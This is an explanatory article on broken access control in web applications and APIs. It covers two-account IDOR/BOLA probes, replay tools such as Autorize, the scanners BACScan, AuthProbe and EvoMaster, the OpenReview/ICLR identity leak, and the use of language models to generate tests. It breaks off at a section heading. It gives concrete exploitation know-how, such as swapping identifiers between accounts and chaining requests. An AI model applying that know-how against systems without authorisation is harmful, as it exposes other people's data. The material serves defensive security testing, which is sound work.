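# Language models as generators of tests for broken access control in web applications and APIs

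## What is a cross-user probe, and why is the bug it looks for hard to recognise?

An application has broken access control when it lets a user see or do something they have no right to see or do. A clinic's website has this flaw if a patient can open another patient's records or use the page for managing staff accounts. Testers look for such flaws with cross-user probes, which are requests sent with one user's login that refer to another user's data or to a function of another role. Writing a good probe takes some understanding of what the application is for, so people long wrote them by hand. Since 2024, companies and academic groups have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for much of this work. The model infers who should own what from a description of the application or a recording of its traffic.

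Broken access control ranks first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. Contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications, and on average 3.73% of those tested had at least one weakness in the category. The category covers 40 kinds of weakness, not all of which involve one user reaching another's data. OWASP also warns that its data largely reflect what the industry can test automatically. Cross-user flaws are hard to test that way, so the 3.73% figure may well understate how common they are.

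### Endpoints, tokens and permissions

A web application keeps its data on a server. The web page or phone app fetches that data through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the server accepts. Each kind of request is an endpoint, made up of a verb and a path. GET reads something, POST creates it, PUT and PATCH change it, and DELETE removes it, so `GET /visits/417` is a request to read visit number 417. Every response includes a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success, 201 for a newly created object and 404 for "not found".

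When a user logs in, the server issues a token, a string of characters that the browser attaches to each later request so that the user does not have to retype the password. An API specification is a machine-readable list of an API's endpoints, parameters and responses, usually in the OpenAPI format. Developers write one so that other programs can call the API, and testing tools can read it too.

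Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person may do. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) explains that HTTP status codes distinguish the two: 401 means that the server could not authenticate the caller, and 403 means that it authenticated the caller but refused the request. A user with a valid token should not get a 401, but whether they should get a 403 depends on rules set by each application's developers.

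### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic runs a small application for two patients, Lena and Omar, and a receptionist, Ruth. Patients can attach notes to a visit for the doctor to read. The API has four endpoints.

| Endpoint | What it does | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| `POST /visits` | Creates a visit | Patients for themselves, Ruth for anyone |
| `GET /visits/{visit_id}` | Returns one visit and its notes | The patient whose visit it is, and Ruth |
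| `DELETE /visits/{visit_id}/notes/{note_id}` | Deletes a note on a visit | The patient whose visit it is |
| `GET /patients` | Lists all patients | Ruth only |

Lena's visit has the number 417 and Omar's has 418. Omar logs in, opens his own visit, changes 418 to 417 in the request and receives Lena's. This is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user changes an identifier to reach an object he has no right to. OWASP calls the missing check broken object level authorization (BOLA), and in APIs the two terms mean the same thing. The field Omar changed, `visit_id`, is a reference parameter because its value points to an object. Reading Lena's visit is a read violation. Deleting her note would be a modification violation.

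Now suppose Omar sends `GET /patients` and receives the whole list. He hasn't changed any identifier. The server failed to check whether a patient may call that function, which is broken function level authorization (BFLA).

A second pair of terms describes what the attacker gains. When Omar reads Lena's visit, he gets the access of another user of his own rank, which is horizontal privilege escalation. When he lists the patients, he gets the access of a higher rank, which is vertical privilege escalation. BOLA usually goes with horizontal escalation and BFLA with vertical, but practitioners do not apply this pairing strictly. One example is a flaw in Harbor, a system for storing packaged software. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it with BOLABuster, its testing method built on language models. The flaw let users with the Maintainer role create,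 change and delete project metadata, although the official documentation reserves those actions for administrators. Unit 42 classified the bug as BOLA, even though the escalation was vertical.

OWASP's separate list of API weaknesses, last published in 2023, ranks BOLA first and BFLA fifth. Broken object property level authorization, where the missing check is on individual fields of an object, is third in the copy of the list that Palo Alto Networks publishes. Three of the top five entries are therefore authorization failures. However, Sahin and colleagues cite a review by the security company 42Crunch of 200 API vulnerabilities and exploits from 2024 and 2025, which found that the most frequent API flaw of 2025 was missing authentication, a cruder mistake because the attacker needs no login.

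### The two-account test

The basic test for BOLA needs two accounts and an object that belongs to one of them.

1. The tester logs in as Lena and as Omar and keeps both tokens.
2. With Lena's token, the tester sends `POST /visits`. The server responds with 201 and the number of the new visit, say 430.
3. Still with Lena's token, the tester reads visit 430 and gets a 200. The visit exists, then, and the request is well formed.
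4. With Omar's token, the tester sends the same `GET /visits/430`.
5. The tester compares the outcome with what should have happened, which is that Omar gets nothing.

A 403 at step 4 means that the check worked. A 404 usually means the same, because the HTTP standard lets a server hide the existence of an object from people who may not see it. A 200 with Lena's visit in the body shows that the bug is present. A 401 or a 400 is inconclusive, because the 401 may only mean that Omar's token has expired, and the 400, the code for a malformed request, may only mean that the tester left out a field. When the probe is a deletion, the status code alone is weak evidence, so the tester should log in as Lena again and check whether the note is still there.

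Step 2 matters because only the identifier of an existing object can expose the flaw, as Unit 42 point out. A program that fills in random numbers will mostly get 404s, so an earlier request has to supply the identifier. An endpoint that returns an identifier is a producer, and one that needs it as input is a consumer; here `POST /visits` produces the number that `GET /visits/{visit_id}` consumes. To delete a note, the tester first needs a visit and then a note on it. Many scanners treat each request separately and never build such chains, according to Cosgrove, Povel and Reddig. Their *Active defense* describes a scanner from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that plays both "owner" and "attacker". Unit 42 schedule deletions and updates for the end of a run, because a later test may need an object that an earlier one would have removed.

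The test for BFLA is shorter. The tester calls `GET /patients` with Ruth's token to confirm that it works, then with Omar's. Replay tools such as Autorize automate the last two steps of either test by repeating one user's recorded requests with another user's login.

### Why the forbidden request looks valid

Here are two requests from Omar, the first for his own visit and the second for Lena's.

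```
GET /visits/418
Authorization: Bearer omar-token

GET /visits/417
Authorization: Bearer omar-token
```

He is allowed to send the first request but not the second, and they differ by only one digit. Both have a valid token and correct syntax. Cosgrove and colleagues give a similar example from a food-delivery service, where an attacker changes the delivery address on somebody else's paid order. The headers, token and data format are all valid, so a web application firewall, which blocks traffic resembling known attacks, lets the request through. Unit 42 notes that a successful attack typically returns an ordinary 200 status, with no error and no suspicious content in the request or the response.

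SQL injection is easier to recognise. Suppose the clinic had a search box, and the server pasted whatever the user typed straight into a database command. An attacker could type a fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, and the database would execute it. A scanner can recognise this bug without any information about clinics, because user input must never reach a query in a form that can alter the query, whatever the application does. The attack also tends to be visible, since the input contains code where a name or a date should be.

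No rule of that kind covers Omar's request. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a few lines of code that fetch an invoice by its number for any logged-in user. The code has a serious hole if each invoice belongs to one account, but it is correct if invoices are shared documents. The paper defines the policy as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when user u may act on resource r. Source-code scanners can check that an endpoint has some guard. The invoice code has one, a login check, but any customer with an account passes it.

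The missing fact is thus the ownership relation: the rule, often unwritten, that says which user or group an object belongs to and who may act on it. One might hope to find it in the API specification. This is roughly how the clinic's OpenAPI file would describe reading a visit:

```
/visits/{visit_id}:
  get:
    summary: Read a visit
    parameters:
      - name: visit_id
        in: path
        required: true
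        schema:
          type: integer
```

Nothing in this specification ties a visit to a patient. Sahin and colleagues observe that OpenAPI cannot express access policies, so the format has no standard place for such a rule. Formal policy languages exist, but Sahin and colleagues have never come across a REST API (the most common type on the web) that uses XACML, the best known of them, and none of the open-source APIs they found or the companies they work with use the newer alternatives. Still, anybody who reads "visit" in a clinic's specification will guess that it belongs to a patient and that other patients should not see it. The reason for using a language model is that it can make the same guess.

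The guess can be wrong. Sahin and colleagues give the exceptions of a forum moderator, who may delete other people's messages, and parents, who share access to their child's records. If Lena is Omar's young daughter, the clinic may want his request to return a 200. Even the people who build and test an application sometimes disagree about what it is supposed to do.

### The ICLR case

In November 2025 a flaw of this kind disrupted the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences. ICLR uses the OpenReview platform for peer review, which depends on authors and reviewers not knowing each other's names. On 27 November someone told the organisers that the platform's API was leaking these names. Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025) quotes OpenReview's explanation that an endpoint for searching user profiles returned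 identities without proper authorization checks.

OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after the report, but by ICLR's account attackers had already collected the details of more than ten thousand papers, 45% of the conference's total, and the data were circulating online. One person posted comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers. Outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze the discussion, returned all reviews and scores to their state before it began, and gave every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. They had to go back that far because the flaw, as ICLR later explained, had been live for three weeks before the mass download, and people had reportedly exploited it as early as 11 November.

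The search did nothing technically unusual. It returned profiles, and conference organisers have good reason to look up who is reviewing what. The response was wrong only because of who received it. A tester with an ordinary author's account could have found the bug with one request, but would have had to know that reviewers' names are secret from authors. A rival platform, HotCRP, had a similar failure within two months. *Security notice 202601*, by HotCRP's developer Kohler (2026), reports that an attacker, before being stopped, used an API flaw to download about 500 papers that other authors had submitted to a security conference.

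### Oracles, precision and recall

A test's oracle is its procedure for deciding whether it has found a bug. Some oracles are easy to build, such as one that looks for server crashes, because a request that crashes the server reveals a fault in any application. Otherwise the tester needs to know the correct output, and software researchers call the difficulty of knowing it the oracle problem. A naive oracle for the clinic would flag every time one user gets a 200 response for an object that another user created. It would catch Omar reading Lena's visit, but it would also raise a false alarm each time Ruth opened that visit at the front desk.

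Precision and recall measure how well a tool finds bugs. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the tool reports. Suppose the clinic's API has grown to 50 endpoints, 10 of which have an access-control flaw. If a tool flags 8 endpoints and 6 of them are flawed, its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A tool that flagged all 50 would have 100% recall but only 20% precision, and somebody would have to read through 40 false alarms.

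Nobody knows how many flaws a live application has, so recall is measured on collections of known bugs. Duarte and colleagues, whose tool directs language models through an application's source code, assembled 30 published flaws, and the tool found 19 of them, a recall of 63%. To measure precision, they had a language model check the tool's reports, and it confirmed 51% of them. The two percentages cover different sets of bugs, because recall was measured only on flaws already published and precision on everything the tool reported. The precision figure also depends on a model's judgement of what each application was meant to allow.

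## How well do replay tools and rule-based scanners work without a language model?

Security testers had automated much of the two-account test before they turned to language models. *BACScan* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three tools that work without language models on a set of 98 access-control flaws. Autorize, a replay tool, found 66 of the flaws and raised 34 false alarms. The paper's own scanner, also called BACScan, found 89 and raised 8 false alarms, although more than half of the 98 were flaws that it had itself discovered. The two tools found almost the same number of read violations. Nearly all of the gap came from modification violations, where it is harder to tell from outside whether an attack has worked.

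### Replaying requests with Autorize

Autorize is an extension for Burp Suite, a toolkit from PortSwigger that sits between a browser and a server and records the requests. Barak Tawily wrote Autorize while working at the security company AppSec Labs, between 2013 and 2015. According to AppSec Labs' *Autorize* page, testers there had been repeating every request as every role by hand, which was the most valuable and most tedious part of their work.

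According to PortSwigger's *Autorize* listing, the tester gives the extension the login of a user with few privileges, then browses the application as one with more privileges. Autorize repeats every request with the first user's login and, optionally, with no login.

In the clinic, the tester would paste in Omar's token and browse as Ruth. When Ruth opens the list of patients, Autorize sends `GET /patients` again as Omar, and a matching response points to BFLA. To look for BOLA, the tester browses as Lena instead. When Lena opens visit 417, Autorize requests visit 417 as Omar. Autorize changes the login but not the identifiers, so nobody has to work out which field is the reference parameter. But it tests only the requests that someone makes while it is running.

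Autorize then compares the responses and gives one of three verdicts. "Enforced!" means the server appears to have refused the replayed request, and "Bypassed!" means the server appears to have granted it. "Is Enforced???" means the response differed from the original, but Autorize could not tell whether it was a refusal.

Black Hills Infosec's *Finding Access Control Vulnerabilities with Autorize* shows how reliable Autorize's verdicts are on Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop that OWASP maintains for practice. The tester browsed as an administrator and gave Autorize an ordinary customer's login.

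- For a request that fetches products, Autorize reported a bypass. All three responses were identical, but anyone may see what a shop sells, so this was a false alarm.
- For a request that returns the caller's own identity, it was undecided. The responses differed because each caller had correctly received their own details.
- For a request that adds an item to the administrator's basket, it reported that the server had enforced its rules, which was right.
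- A request to view that basket exposed a real flaw. The server returned the administrator's basket to the customer, and even to a visitor who had not logged in.

Someone therefore has to decide what each response means. The responses in the product and basket examples follow the same pattern, but products are public and baskets are private, and Autorize has no information about that difference.

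### Where comparing responses goes wrong

Research scanners also automate the browsing. The usual design, as Liu and colleagues describe it, needs an attacker's account and a victim's account. The scanner crawls the application with each account, following links and submitting forms to find as many pages as it can. It discards the pages that both users can reach, which removes false alarms like the one about products. It then requests the victim's remaining pages with the attacker's login and reports a flaw if the response is similar enough to the victim's. Two recent scanners use a similarity threshold of 0.7.

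This response-similarity oracle works well for read violations, because the response contains the stolen data. When the attacker changes or deletes something, the response may not show whether the change went through, so the oracle can produce false positives or false negatives.

Suppose the clinic adds a form for patients to change their phone numbers. The request contains a patient number and the new phone number, and the server replies with the profile of whoever sent it. A scanner replays Lena's request with Omar's login. The server doesn't check whose profile it is changing, so it overwrites Lena's phone number, then replies with Omar's profile. This reply looks very different from the one Lena received, so the scanner reports no flaw even though the attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in WeBid, an open-source auction program.

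Now suppose the scanner replays Lena's request to delete a note, again with Omar's login. This time the server correctly refuses, but it redirects every delete request to the list of visits, whether or not it has deleted anything. Omar and Lena get the same redirect, so the scanner reports a flaw that does not exist. The open-source shop SuperMarket handles order deletion this way.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to test only requests that read data. *Automated Black Box Detection of HTTP GET Request-based Access Control Vulnerabilities* (Kushnir, Favre and colleagues, 2021) took this approach, which left out every flaw that lets an attacker change data through other HTTP methods. *A2CT* (Schlaubitz, Veyisoglu and Rennhard, 2025) describes a later tool from the same group that covers GET, POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, and reports that the tool found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

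### How BACScan confirms a change

To check whether Omar has deleted Lena's note, a human tester logs in as Lena and looks for it. BACScan automates this check. It has to find where in the application the note would appear, which it does by planting recognisable text and searching for it. Liu and colleagues call these pieces of text "tokens", but "marker" is clearer here because they are unrelated to login tokens. In the clinic, the procedure would go as follows.

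1. BACScan crawls the application as Lena and as Omar, records which page leads to which, and discards the pages that both can see.
2. During Lena's crawl it intercepts each request that changes data, such as the form for adding a note. It replaces the values in the request with random strings of six letters, such as `qwzrtb`, and lets the request continue. It leaves dates, email addresses and other values with a fixed format alone.
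3. Still as Lena, it revisits pages until it finds one on which the marker has appeared. If `qwzrtb` now stands among the notes on Lena's visit, the page for that visit is the status page of the note form. BACScan records a link between the two. A marker that disappears from a page links that page to a deletion in the same way.
4. It sends the note form again with Omar's login and a new marker.
5. It reopens the status page as Lena. If the new marker is there, Omar has written into Lena's record, and BACScan reports a modification violation.

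For an update, BACScan checks whether a new marker has replaced the old one, and for a deletion it checks whether the marker is gone. The crawl in step 2 has usually deleted the original object already, so to test a deletion BACScan first creates a new note as Lena and then tries to delete it as Omar. The links from step 3 connect each page that changes data to a page that shows the data, forming what the paper calls an inter-page data dependency graph.

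Step 3 could take very long on a large application, so BACScan ranks the candidate pages. For a request *m* that changes data and a page *r* that might show the result, the score is

S(m, r) = 0.4 / (1 + d) + 0.3 × p + 0.3 / n

Here *d* is the edit distance between the web address of page *r* and the address to which the server redirects the user after the change. Developers often redirect users to a page that shows what they have just altered, so a small *d* suggests that *r* shows the change. *p* is the share of the request's parameter names that appear on page *r*, and *n* is the distance between the two pages in the crawl. BACScan tries pages from highest to lowest score and stops at the first one that shows the marker. A full test took 1.1 hours per application on average, compared with 2.3 hours for a version that searched the pages in random order.

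The check in step 5 shows that Omar changed Lena's record, but it cannot show that he lacked permission. BACScan assumes that a user of equal or lower rank has no right to change what is on the victim's private pages, so it will report a violation even if Omar is Lena's father and the clinic lets parents add notes for their children. This assumption caused no false reports in the evaluation, where all 53 modification violations that BACScan reported were real.

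### The comparison in counts

Liu and colleagues tested BACScan on 20 open-source applications. Six had a total of 44 known access-control flaws, and the other 14 had none on record. BACScan found 35 of the known flaws and 54 new ones. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed 39 vulnerabilities, and 35 had received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One of the new flaws, in the hospital system OpenEMR, allowed an attacker to alter any patient's diagnosis or medication.

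Deletion was the most vulnerable operation, accounting for 31% of the links in BACScan's graphs but nearly half of the vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded from the source code that developers often write deletion code that acts on whatever ID number the request contains. Code that creates or updates an object usually ties the data to the current user, which serves as an unplanned access check.

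For the comparison, Liu and colleagues combined the 44 known flaws with the 54 new ones. The third tool was EvoCrawl, a 2025 research scanner that explores an application with evolutionary search and then applies the response-similarity oracle. The table shows each tool's counts, and the pooled rows combine the two kinds of violation.

| Tool | Violations | True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
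|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCrawl | Modification | 17 | 16 | 40 | 51.5% | 29.8% |
| | Read | 23 | 9 | 18 | 71.9% | 56.1% |
| | Pooled | 40 | 25 | 58 | 61.5% | 40.8% |
| Burp Suite with Autorize | Modification | 31 | 19 | 26 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| | Read | 35 | 15 | 6 | 70.0% | 85.4% |
| | Pooled | 66 | 34 | 32 | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| BACScan | Modification | 53 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 93.0% |
| | Read | 36 | 8 | 5 | 81.8% | 87.8% |
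| | Pooled | 89 | 8 | 9 | 91.8% | 90.8% |

The paper's introduction gives failure rates of 70.97% and 86.96% for the older oracle on modification violations, but these rates do not follow from the counts.

BACScan uses the similarity oracle for reads, where it found only one more flaw than Autorize. All 8 of BACScan's false alarms also came from that oracle. EvoCrawl did worse than Autorize partly because it filters out user-specific content before comparing pages. The filter was meant to remove details such as usernames, but it also removed data such as a customer's orders, which caused 21 of EvoCrawl's misses.

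The reference set favours BACScan. It includes 54 flaws that BACScan discovered, so BACScan could not miss any of them, but it would omit any real flaw that only Autorize could find in the 14 other applications. BACScan found 35 of the 44 flaws that were known beforehand, a recall of 80%. The paper gives no separate figure for Autorize on those 44, but the reported totals imply that it found at least 14 and possibly all of them. BACScan's advantage on modification violations is still credible, because the researchers could trace many of the other tools' errors to responses that carried no information about the change, but the size of that advantage on an independent set is unknown.

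The test also did not include the human tester who normally operates Autorize. Liu and colleagues used Burp Suite's automatic scan to browse instead, so the result depends on how much of each application the scan reached. A tester who knows the application would open more of its pages and could discard false alarms such as the public product list. Limited crawling also caused 7 of BACScan's 9 misses. The other 2 came from incomplete links between pages, and in one of those the request contained only a number, so it could not hold a marker made of letters.

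### Rules that read an API specification

Many APIs have no pages for a crawler to click through, but a program can apply fixed rules to the endpoints listed in an API's specification. Barabanov, Dergunov and colleagues (2022) built an early tool of this type in *Automatic Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities via API Specification Processing*. They first collected known attacks from vulnerability reports, bug bounty programmes, conference talks and blogs. They also searched the academic literature in August and September 2021 and found only two publications.

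They derived ten attack techniques from this material, in four groups. Each technique has a condition that a program can check in an OpenAPI file. If an endpoint requires a login and takes a numeric identifier, the tool suggests trying other numbers. If a parameter is a list of identifiers, it suggests adding another user's identifier. If the same parameter name occurs in two places, such as the path and the body, it suggests giving them different values, since the server may check one and use the other. The tool is meant for the design stage, and it lists possible weaknesses and security requirements for the developers.

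Rules of this kind show where a flaw could be, but not whether an object is private. In the paper's example, an endpoint returns information about a pet, and the tool infers that the server must check whether the pet belongs to the user. That requirement would be wrong for a pet shop that shows its animals to everybody.

AuthProbe gets ownership information from the running application. Barach (2026) designed it for recruitment platforms after a 2025 incident at McHire, a hiring chatbot platform, where an endpoint returned applicants' records without checking whether the caller was entitled to them. About 64 million records may have been exposed, although the vendor disputes the scale.

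AuthProbe needs an OpenAPI file and the logins of at least two users. It searches the file for pairs of paths, one that lists objects and one that returns a single object, such as `/applications` and `/applications/{app_id}`. It requests the list as each user and treats the returned objects as the ones that user may read. Next it fetches each object as its owner to record the correct response. Finally, it requests each user's objects with another user's login.

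It reports a leak when three conditions hold:

Leak(a, o) = ok(r) ∧ obj(r) ∧ (id(r) = id(o))

Here *a* is the attacker, *o* the victim's object and *r* the response that the attacker receives. The response counts as a leak if it has a success status, its body is an object, and the identifier in that object is the one requested. The last condition prevents a false alarm when a server sends an error message with the status 200. The formula does not use the owner's copy of the object, although Barach describes the method as a comparison with that copy. Within the object, it checks only the identifier, so a response with the right identifier and none of the private data would still count as a leak.

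The method Barach describes uses no language model. AuthProbe finds the pairs of paths by matching a pattern and checks the responses with the formula above. The scanner's core depends on a small HTTP client and a parser for configuration files. This makes it quick and repeatable, and developers can run it on every new version of their software and block a release that fails.

AuthProbe's method of determining ownership handles some difficult cases well. If the clinic had a `GET /visits` endpoint that showed patients their own visits and showed Ruth all of them, AuthProbe would treat Ruth as authorized to read every visit and would raise no alarm about her. But the method depends on the list being correct. If `GET /visits` wrongly returned everybody's visits to Omar, AuthProbe would treat him as authorized to read them. OpenReview's leak came from a search that returned too much, and a tool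 that uses such a search's results to define permission cannot detect the error.

Patients at the clinic can create a visit and open one by its number, but there is no `GET /visits` endpoint to list visits. AuthProbe would therefore find no pair of paths to test, and a tester would have to describe the resources in a configuration file and supply the identifiers. AuthProbe also tests only reads. Because it doesn't account for roles, it would not detect that Omar can list all patients.

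Barach evaluated AuthProbe on two small recruitment APIs written for the purpose, one vulnerable and one repaired. Two users had three job applications each. AuthProbe reported all six forbidden reads on the vulnerable API, plus two findings about guessable identifiers, and reported nothing on the repaired one. This confirms that the program works as designed, but does not show how many flaws it would find in software that somebody else wrote.

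### Looking for contradictions in status codes

A fuzzer sends many automatically generated requests to provoke failures. RESTler, a fuzzer from Microsoft, already had a rule that one user must not be able to access an object created by another. Sahin and colleagues consider this rule too strict, since it would raise an alarm whenever Ruth opened a patient's visit. Their own approach, in the open-source fuzzer EvoMaster, looks for responses that contradict each other or that hardly any policy would permit. It needs an OpenAPI file and logins for at least two users, but not a written access policy.

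The researchers added seven oracles for authorization and access control to EvoMaster. In their first experiment, EvoMaster tested eight deliberately vulnerable APIs from the outside. In the second, it tested 36 APIs from a research collection and had access to their code. One API was in both groups. Each run lasted an hour, and they repeated it ten times. The table shows the average number of faults per run, totaled across all the APIs in each group.

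| Oracle | What it flags | 8 vulnerable APIs | 36 collected APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed authorization check | A user may not delete an object but may overwrite it, or the reverse | 0 | 0 |
| Existence leakage | A forbidden object gives 403, but one that does not exist gives 404 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Unrecognised login | The server answers 401 to a user whose login works elsewhere | 6.2 | 19.4 |
| Anonymous modification | A change or deletion succeeds without a login | 0 | 20.8 |
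| Ignored anonymous request | The server turns away a request with a login but accepts one without | 0 | 11.1 |
| Leaked stack trace | An error message reveals details of the program's code | 28.7 | 115.4 |
| Hidden endpoint | The server responds at an endpoint that is not in the specification | 21.0 | 96.0 |

The oracle for missed authorization checks comes closest to BOLA. In the clinic, suppose Lena creates a note and Omar receives a 403 when he tries to delete it. EvoMaster, acting as Omar, then tries to overwrite the note. If that succeeds, the developers have probably forgotten a check, because a user who may not delete a note should not normally be able to replace its contents. Sahin and colleagues concede that some unusual policy might permit the combination, but they consider a few false alarms acceptable for a flaw this serious.

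This oracle found only the planted faults. It works only if the server gets at least one check right. If the clinic's developers had forgotten the checks on both deleting and overwriting, both attempts would succeed and there would be no contradiction. The oracle also doesn't cover reads, and none of the other six detects a logged-in user reading another user's object. Omar could open Lena's visit, or list all the patients, without triggering any of the seven.

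The experiment's setup may also have contributed to the absence of findings. Some of the vulnerable APIs let users change their login details, and EvoMaster's random requests sometimes altered the accounts it was using, so it could no longer log in. In an earlier study, the researchers had excluded those endpoints, and the oracle found one missed check in an API called capital. Nobody has established how many such flaws the 36 collected APIs contain, so recall can't be calculated from the lack of findings there.

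Most of the faults the seven oracles found are of other kinds, with leaked stack traces and hidden endpoints making up four fifths of those in the collected APIs. Sahin and colleagues do not count an unrecognised login as a security vulnerability, though it is a nuisance for users, who may think their password has expired.

Some false alarms came from servers that use status codes incorrectly. In one of the collected APIs, which handles child benefit cases for the Norwegian public administration, EvoMaster reported that an endpoint had refused a logged-in user and then accepted the same request without a login. The second response had the status 200, but it contained a message in Norwegian that the request had failed because no active identity matched the person. The researchers note that a tool would have to understand such text, in several languages, to recognise the failure. Later tools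 use a language model for this.

### Testing live websites

All of these evaluations tested software that the researchers ran themselves. On a public website, a successful probe could expose or damage a stranger's data. In *403 Forbidden?*, El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock (2025) tested about a hundred live sites without that risk by registering two accounts on each site and using each account to attack only the other.

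With their program, the Variable Swapping Framework, a researcher uses the site in one browser while another browser repeats every click and entry with the second account. On the clinic's site, one browser would request `/visits/417` as Lena and the other `/visits/418` as Omar. The program detects that these are the same request with different identifiers, then swaps the identifiers but keeps the logins, so Omar requests visit 417. Because both identifiers come from the researchers' own accounts, the program never has to guess one that might belong to somebody else.

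The researchers did not ask the website operators for permission because they expected few replies, and a study of only those who agreed would have been small and probably biased. The Menlo Report, a set of ethical guidelines for computer research, allows researchers to proceed without permission if they can justify it. Their university's ethics board approved the plan, and everyone involved signed a promise not to use what they learned for other purposes. They sent at most 16 probes to each endpoint, always from the same IP address, and each request explained how to opt out. They did not send messages to real users, buy anything or leave permanent ratings. They accepted that the test accounts might violate some sites' terms of service.

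The researchers managed to create a pair of accounts on each of 110 popular websites and to complete their visits on 100. The program extracted 584 different request patterns to probe. The servers responded improperly to 30 of them, on 15 sites. The researchers examined these by hand and concluded that 19, on seven sites, were exploitable vulnerabilities. The others returned worthless data or required identifiers that an attacker could not obtain. On a news site, anyone who entered a donor's email address could access the donor's payment history. A PDF-signing service protected each document only with a long random string in a link, and any user who had the link could download the files and see who was signing.

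Seven sites in a hundred is more than OWASP's average of 3.73%, even though OWASP counts many more kinds of weakness. In a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance. The study covered only users of equal rank, since a researcher cannot register as an administrator, so it gives no information about vertical escalation. It also left out everything behind a payment, and the sites may well have had flaws in the parts the researchers did not visit.

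The program used fixed rules to decide which values to swap, such as looking for names that end in "id" and for long numbers. To test these rules, the researchers went through about 3,000 pairs of requests by hand and marked those worth probing. The rules had selected 500 pairs, of which 203 were worth probing, a precision of about 40%. They had missed another 83, a recall of 71%. Both figures measure only how well the rules chose requests to probe, not how well the program identifies vulnerabilities.

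The largest group of useless probes, 254 of the 584 patterns, targeted public objects. Most were static files such as images, which a better filter could remove. Others looked exactly like the requests the researchers wanted. A request to bookmark an article contains a login, an action and an object identifier, just as a request to delete a private document does. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues could rule it out only because they knew that articles on a news site are public. On average, they had to look at six requests per site and examine three of them in depth. They left automating this last step to future work because it requires understanding what the response means and in what situation the user made the request.

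## How does a language model turn an API specification into two-user tests?

AuthProbe cannot link the clinic's `POST /visits` to `GET /visits/{visit_id}`, because Barach programmed it to match a fixed pattern of paths. BOLABuster, which Unit 42 published in 2024, uses a language model to read the specification instead. Given only an OpenAPI file, it produces scripts in which one user tries to access another user's data.

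Unit 42's *Harnessing LLMs for Automating BOLA Detection* describes five stages: choosing the endpoints at risk, linking producers to consumers, building dependency trees, writing scripts, and running them. A language model, which Unit 42 did not name, does part of this work, and ordinary code does the rest. According to the BSides Las Vegas programme entry for *BOLABuster* (2024), a talk by Jay Chen and Ravid Mazon of Unit 42, the design does not depend on any particular model, but early-generation models made the results less accurate.

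This worked example uses the clinic, with two additions to its API. `POST /visits/{visit_id}/notes` adds a note to a visit, and only that visit's patient may use it. `POST /visits` now accepts an optional `patient_id`, which Ruth fills in when she books for somebody else. The tests below were written by hand, following Unit 42's published description, and are not output from BOLABuster.

### Choosing the endpoints at risk

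BOLABuster looks for endpoints that require a login and take a parameter that identifies a particular object. Unit 42's examples of such parameters are `username`, `email`, `teamId`, `invoiceId` and `visitId`. Code can list the parameters of every endpoint and check for a login requirement if the developers recorded one in the specification. The model helps identify which endpoints return or refer to sensitive data, because that depends on meaning.

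| Endpoint | Identifying parameter | Possible attack by Omar |
|---|---|---|
| `POST /visits` | `patient_id` | Books a visit in Lena's name |
| `GET /visits/{visit_id}` | `visit_id` | Reads Lena's visit |
| `POST /visits/{visit_id}/notes` | `visit_id` | Adds a note to Lena's visit |
| `DELETE /visits/{visit_id}/notes/{note_id}` | `visit_id` and `note_id` | Deletes Lena's note |
| `GET /patients` | None | Not selected |

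`GET /patients` is excluded because a request with no identifier cannot point to somebody else's object. Omar may still be able to call this endpoint when he shouldn't, so a method that selects endpoints this way will tend to miss BFLA.

Suppose the clinic also published its doctors' profiles at `GET /doctors/{doctor_id}`. That endpoint has an identifier too, but the model would have to classify the profiles as data anyone may read. The fixed rules of El Hajj Chehade and colleagues often failed to distinguish such public data from private data. If the model wrongly keeps the profiles, the tool wastes a few requests and perhaps raises a false alarm. Wrongly dropping the visits is worse, because the tool then never tests them and nothing later in the run shows that they are missing.

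### Linking producers to consumers

Next, to find where each identifier can come from, BOLABuster has the model compare the endpoints and judge whether the response from one can supply a value that another requires. If the clinic's developers, like many others, named an object's own number just `id`, the links would look like this:

| Parameter needed | Endpoint that can supply it | Where it appears in the response |
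|---|---|---|
| `visit_id` | `POST /visits` | `id` |
| `note_id` | `POST /visits/{visit_id}/notes` | `id` |
| `note_id` | `GET /visits/{visit_id}` | `id` of each entry under `notes` |
| `patient_id` | `GET /patients` | `id` of each entry |
| `patient_id` | `GET /visits/{visit_id}` | `patient_id` |

A program that looked for identical names would find only the last of these links. To find the others, it would have to work out from the paths and descriptions whether each `id` identifies a visit, a note or a patient.

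Cosgrove and colleagues, who built Cloudflare's scanner, give a similar example. Their food-delivery API returns a new order's number as `id` inside an object called `result`, and the next request takes it as `order_id`. Other developers might call the field `orderId` or `value` and nest it deeper in the response. Microsoft's fuzzer RESTler has long used specifications to infer which requests produce values that others use, without a language model. A rule could also guess that the `id` returned by `POST /visits` belongs in `/visits/{visit_id}`, since one path continues the other. Cosgrove and colleagues' conclusion that hand-written rules cannot cope with such variety is therefore too general. The model's advantage lies in the irregular cases, and neither Unit 42 nor Cloudflare has reported how common those are.

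Even a correct link may be useless in a given test. `GET /patients` returns patients' numbers, but only Ruth may call it, so a test between two patients cannot rely on it. Sahin and colleagues noted that OpenAPI cannot express such a restriction, so the tool detects it only when a request fails. Lena can instead get her own `patient_id` by reading one of her visits.

### Building a dependency tree

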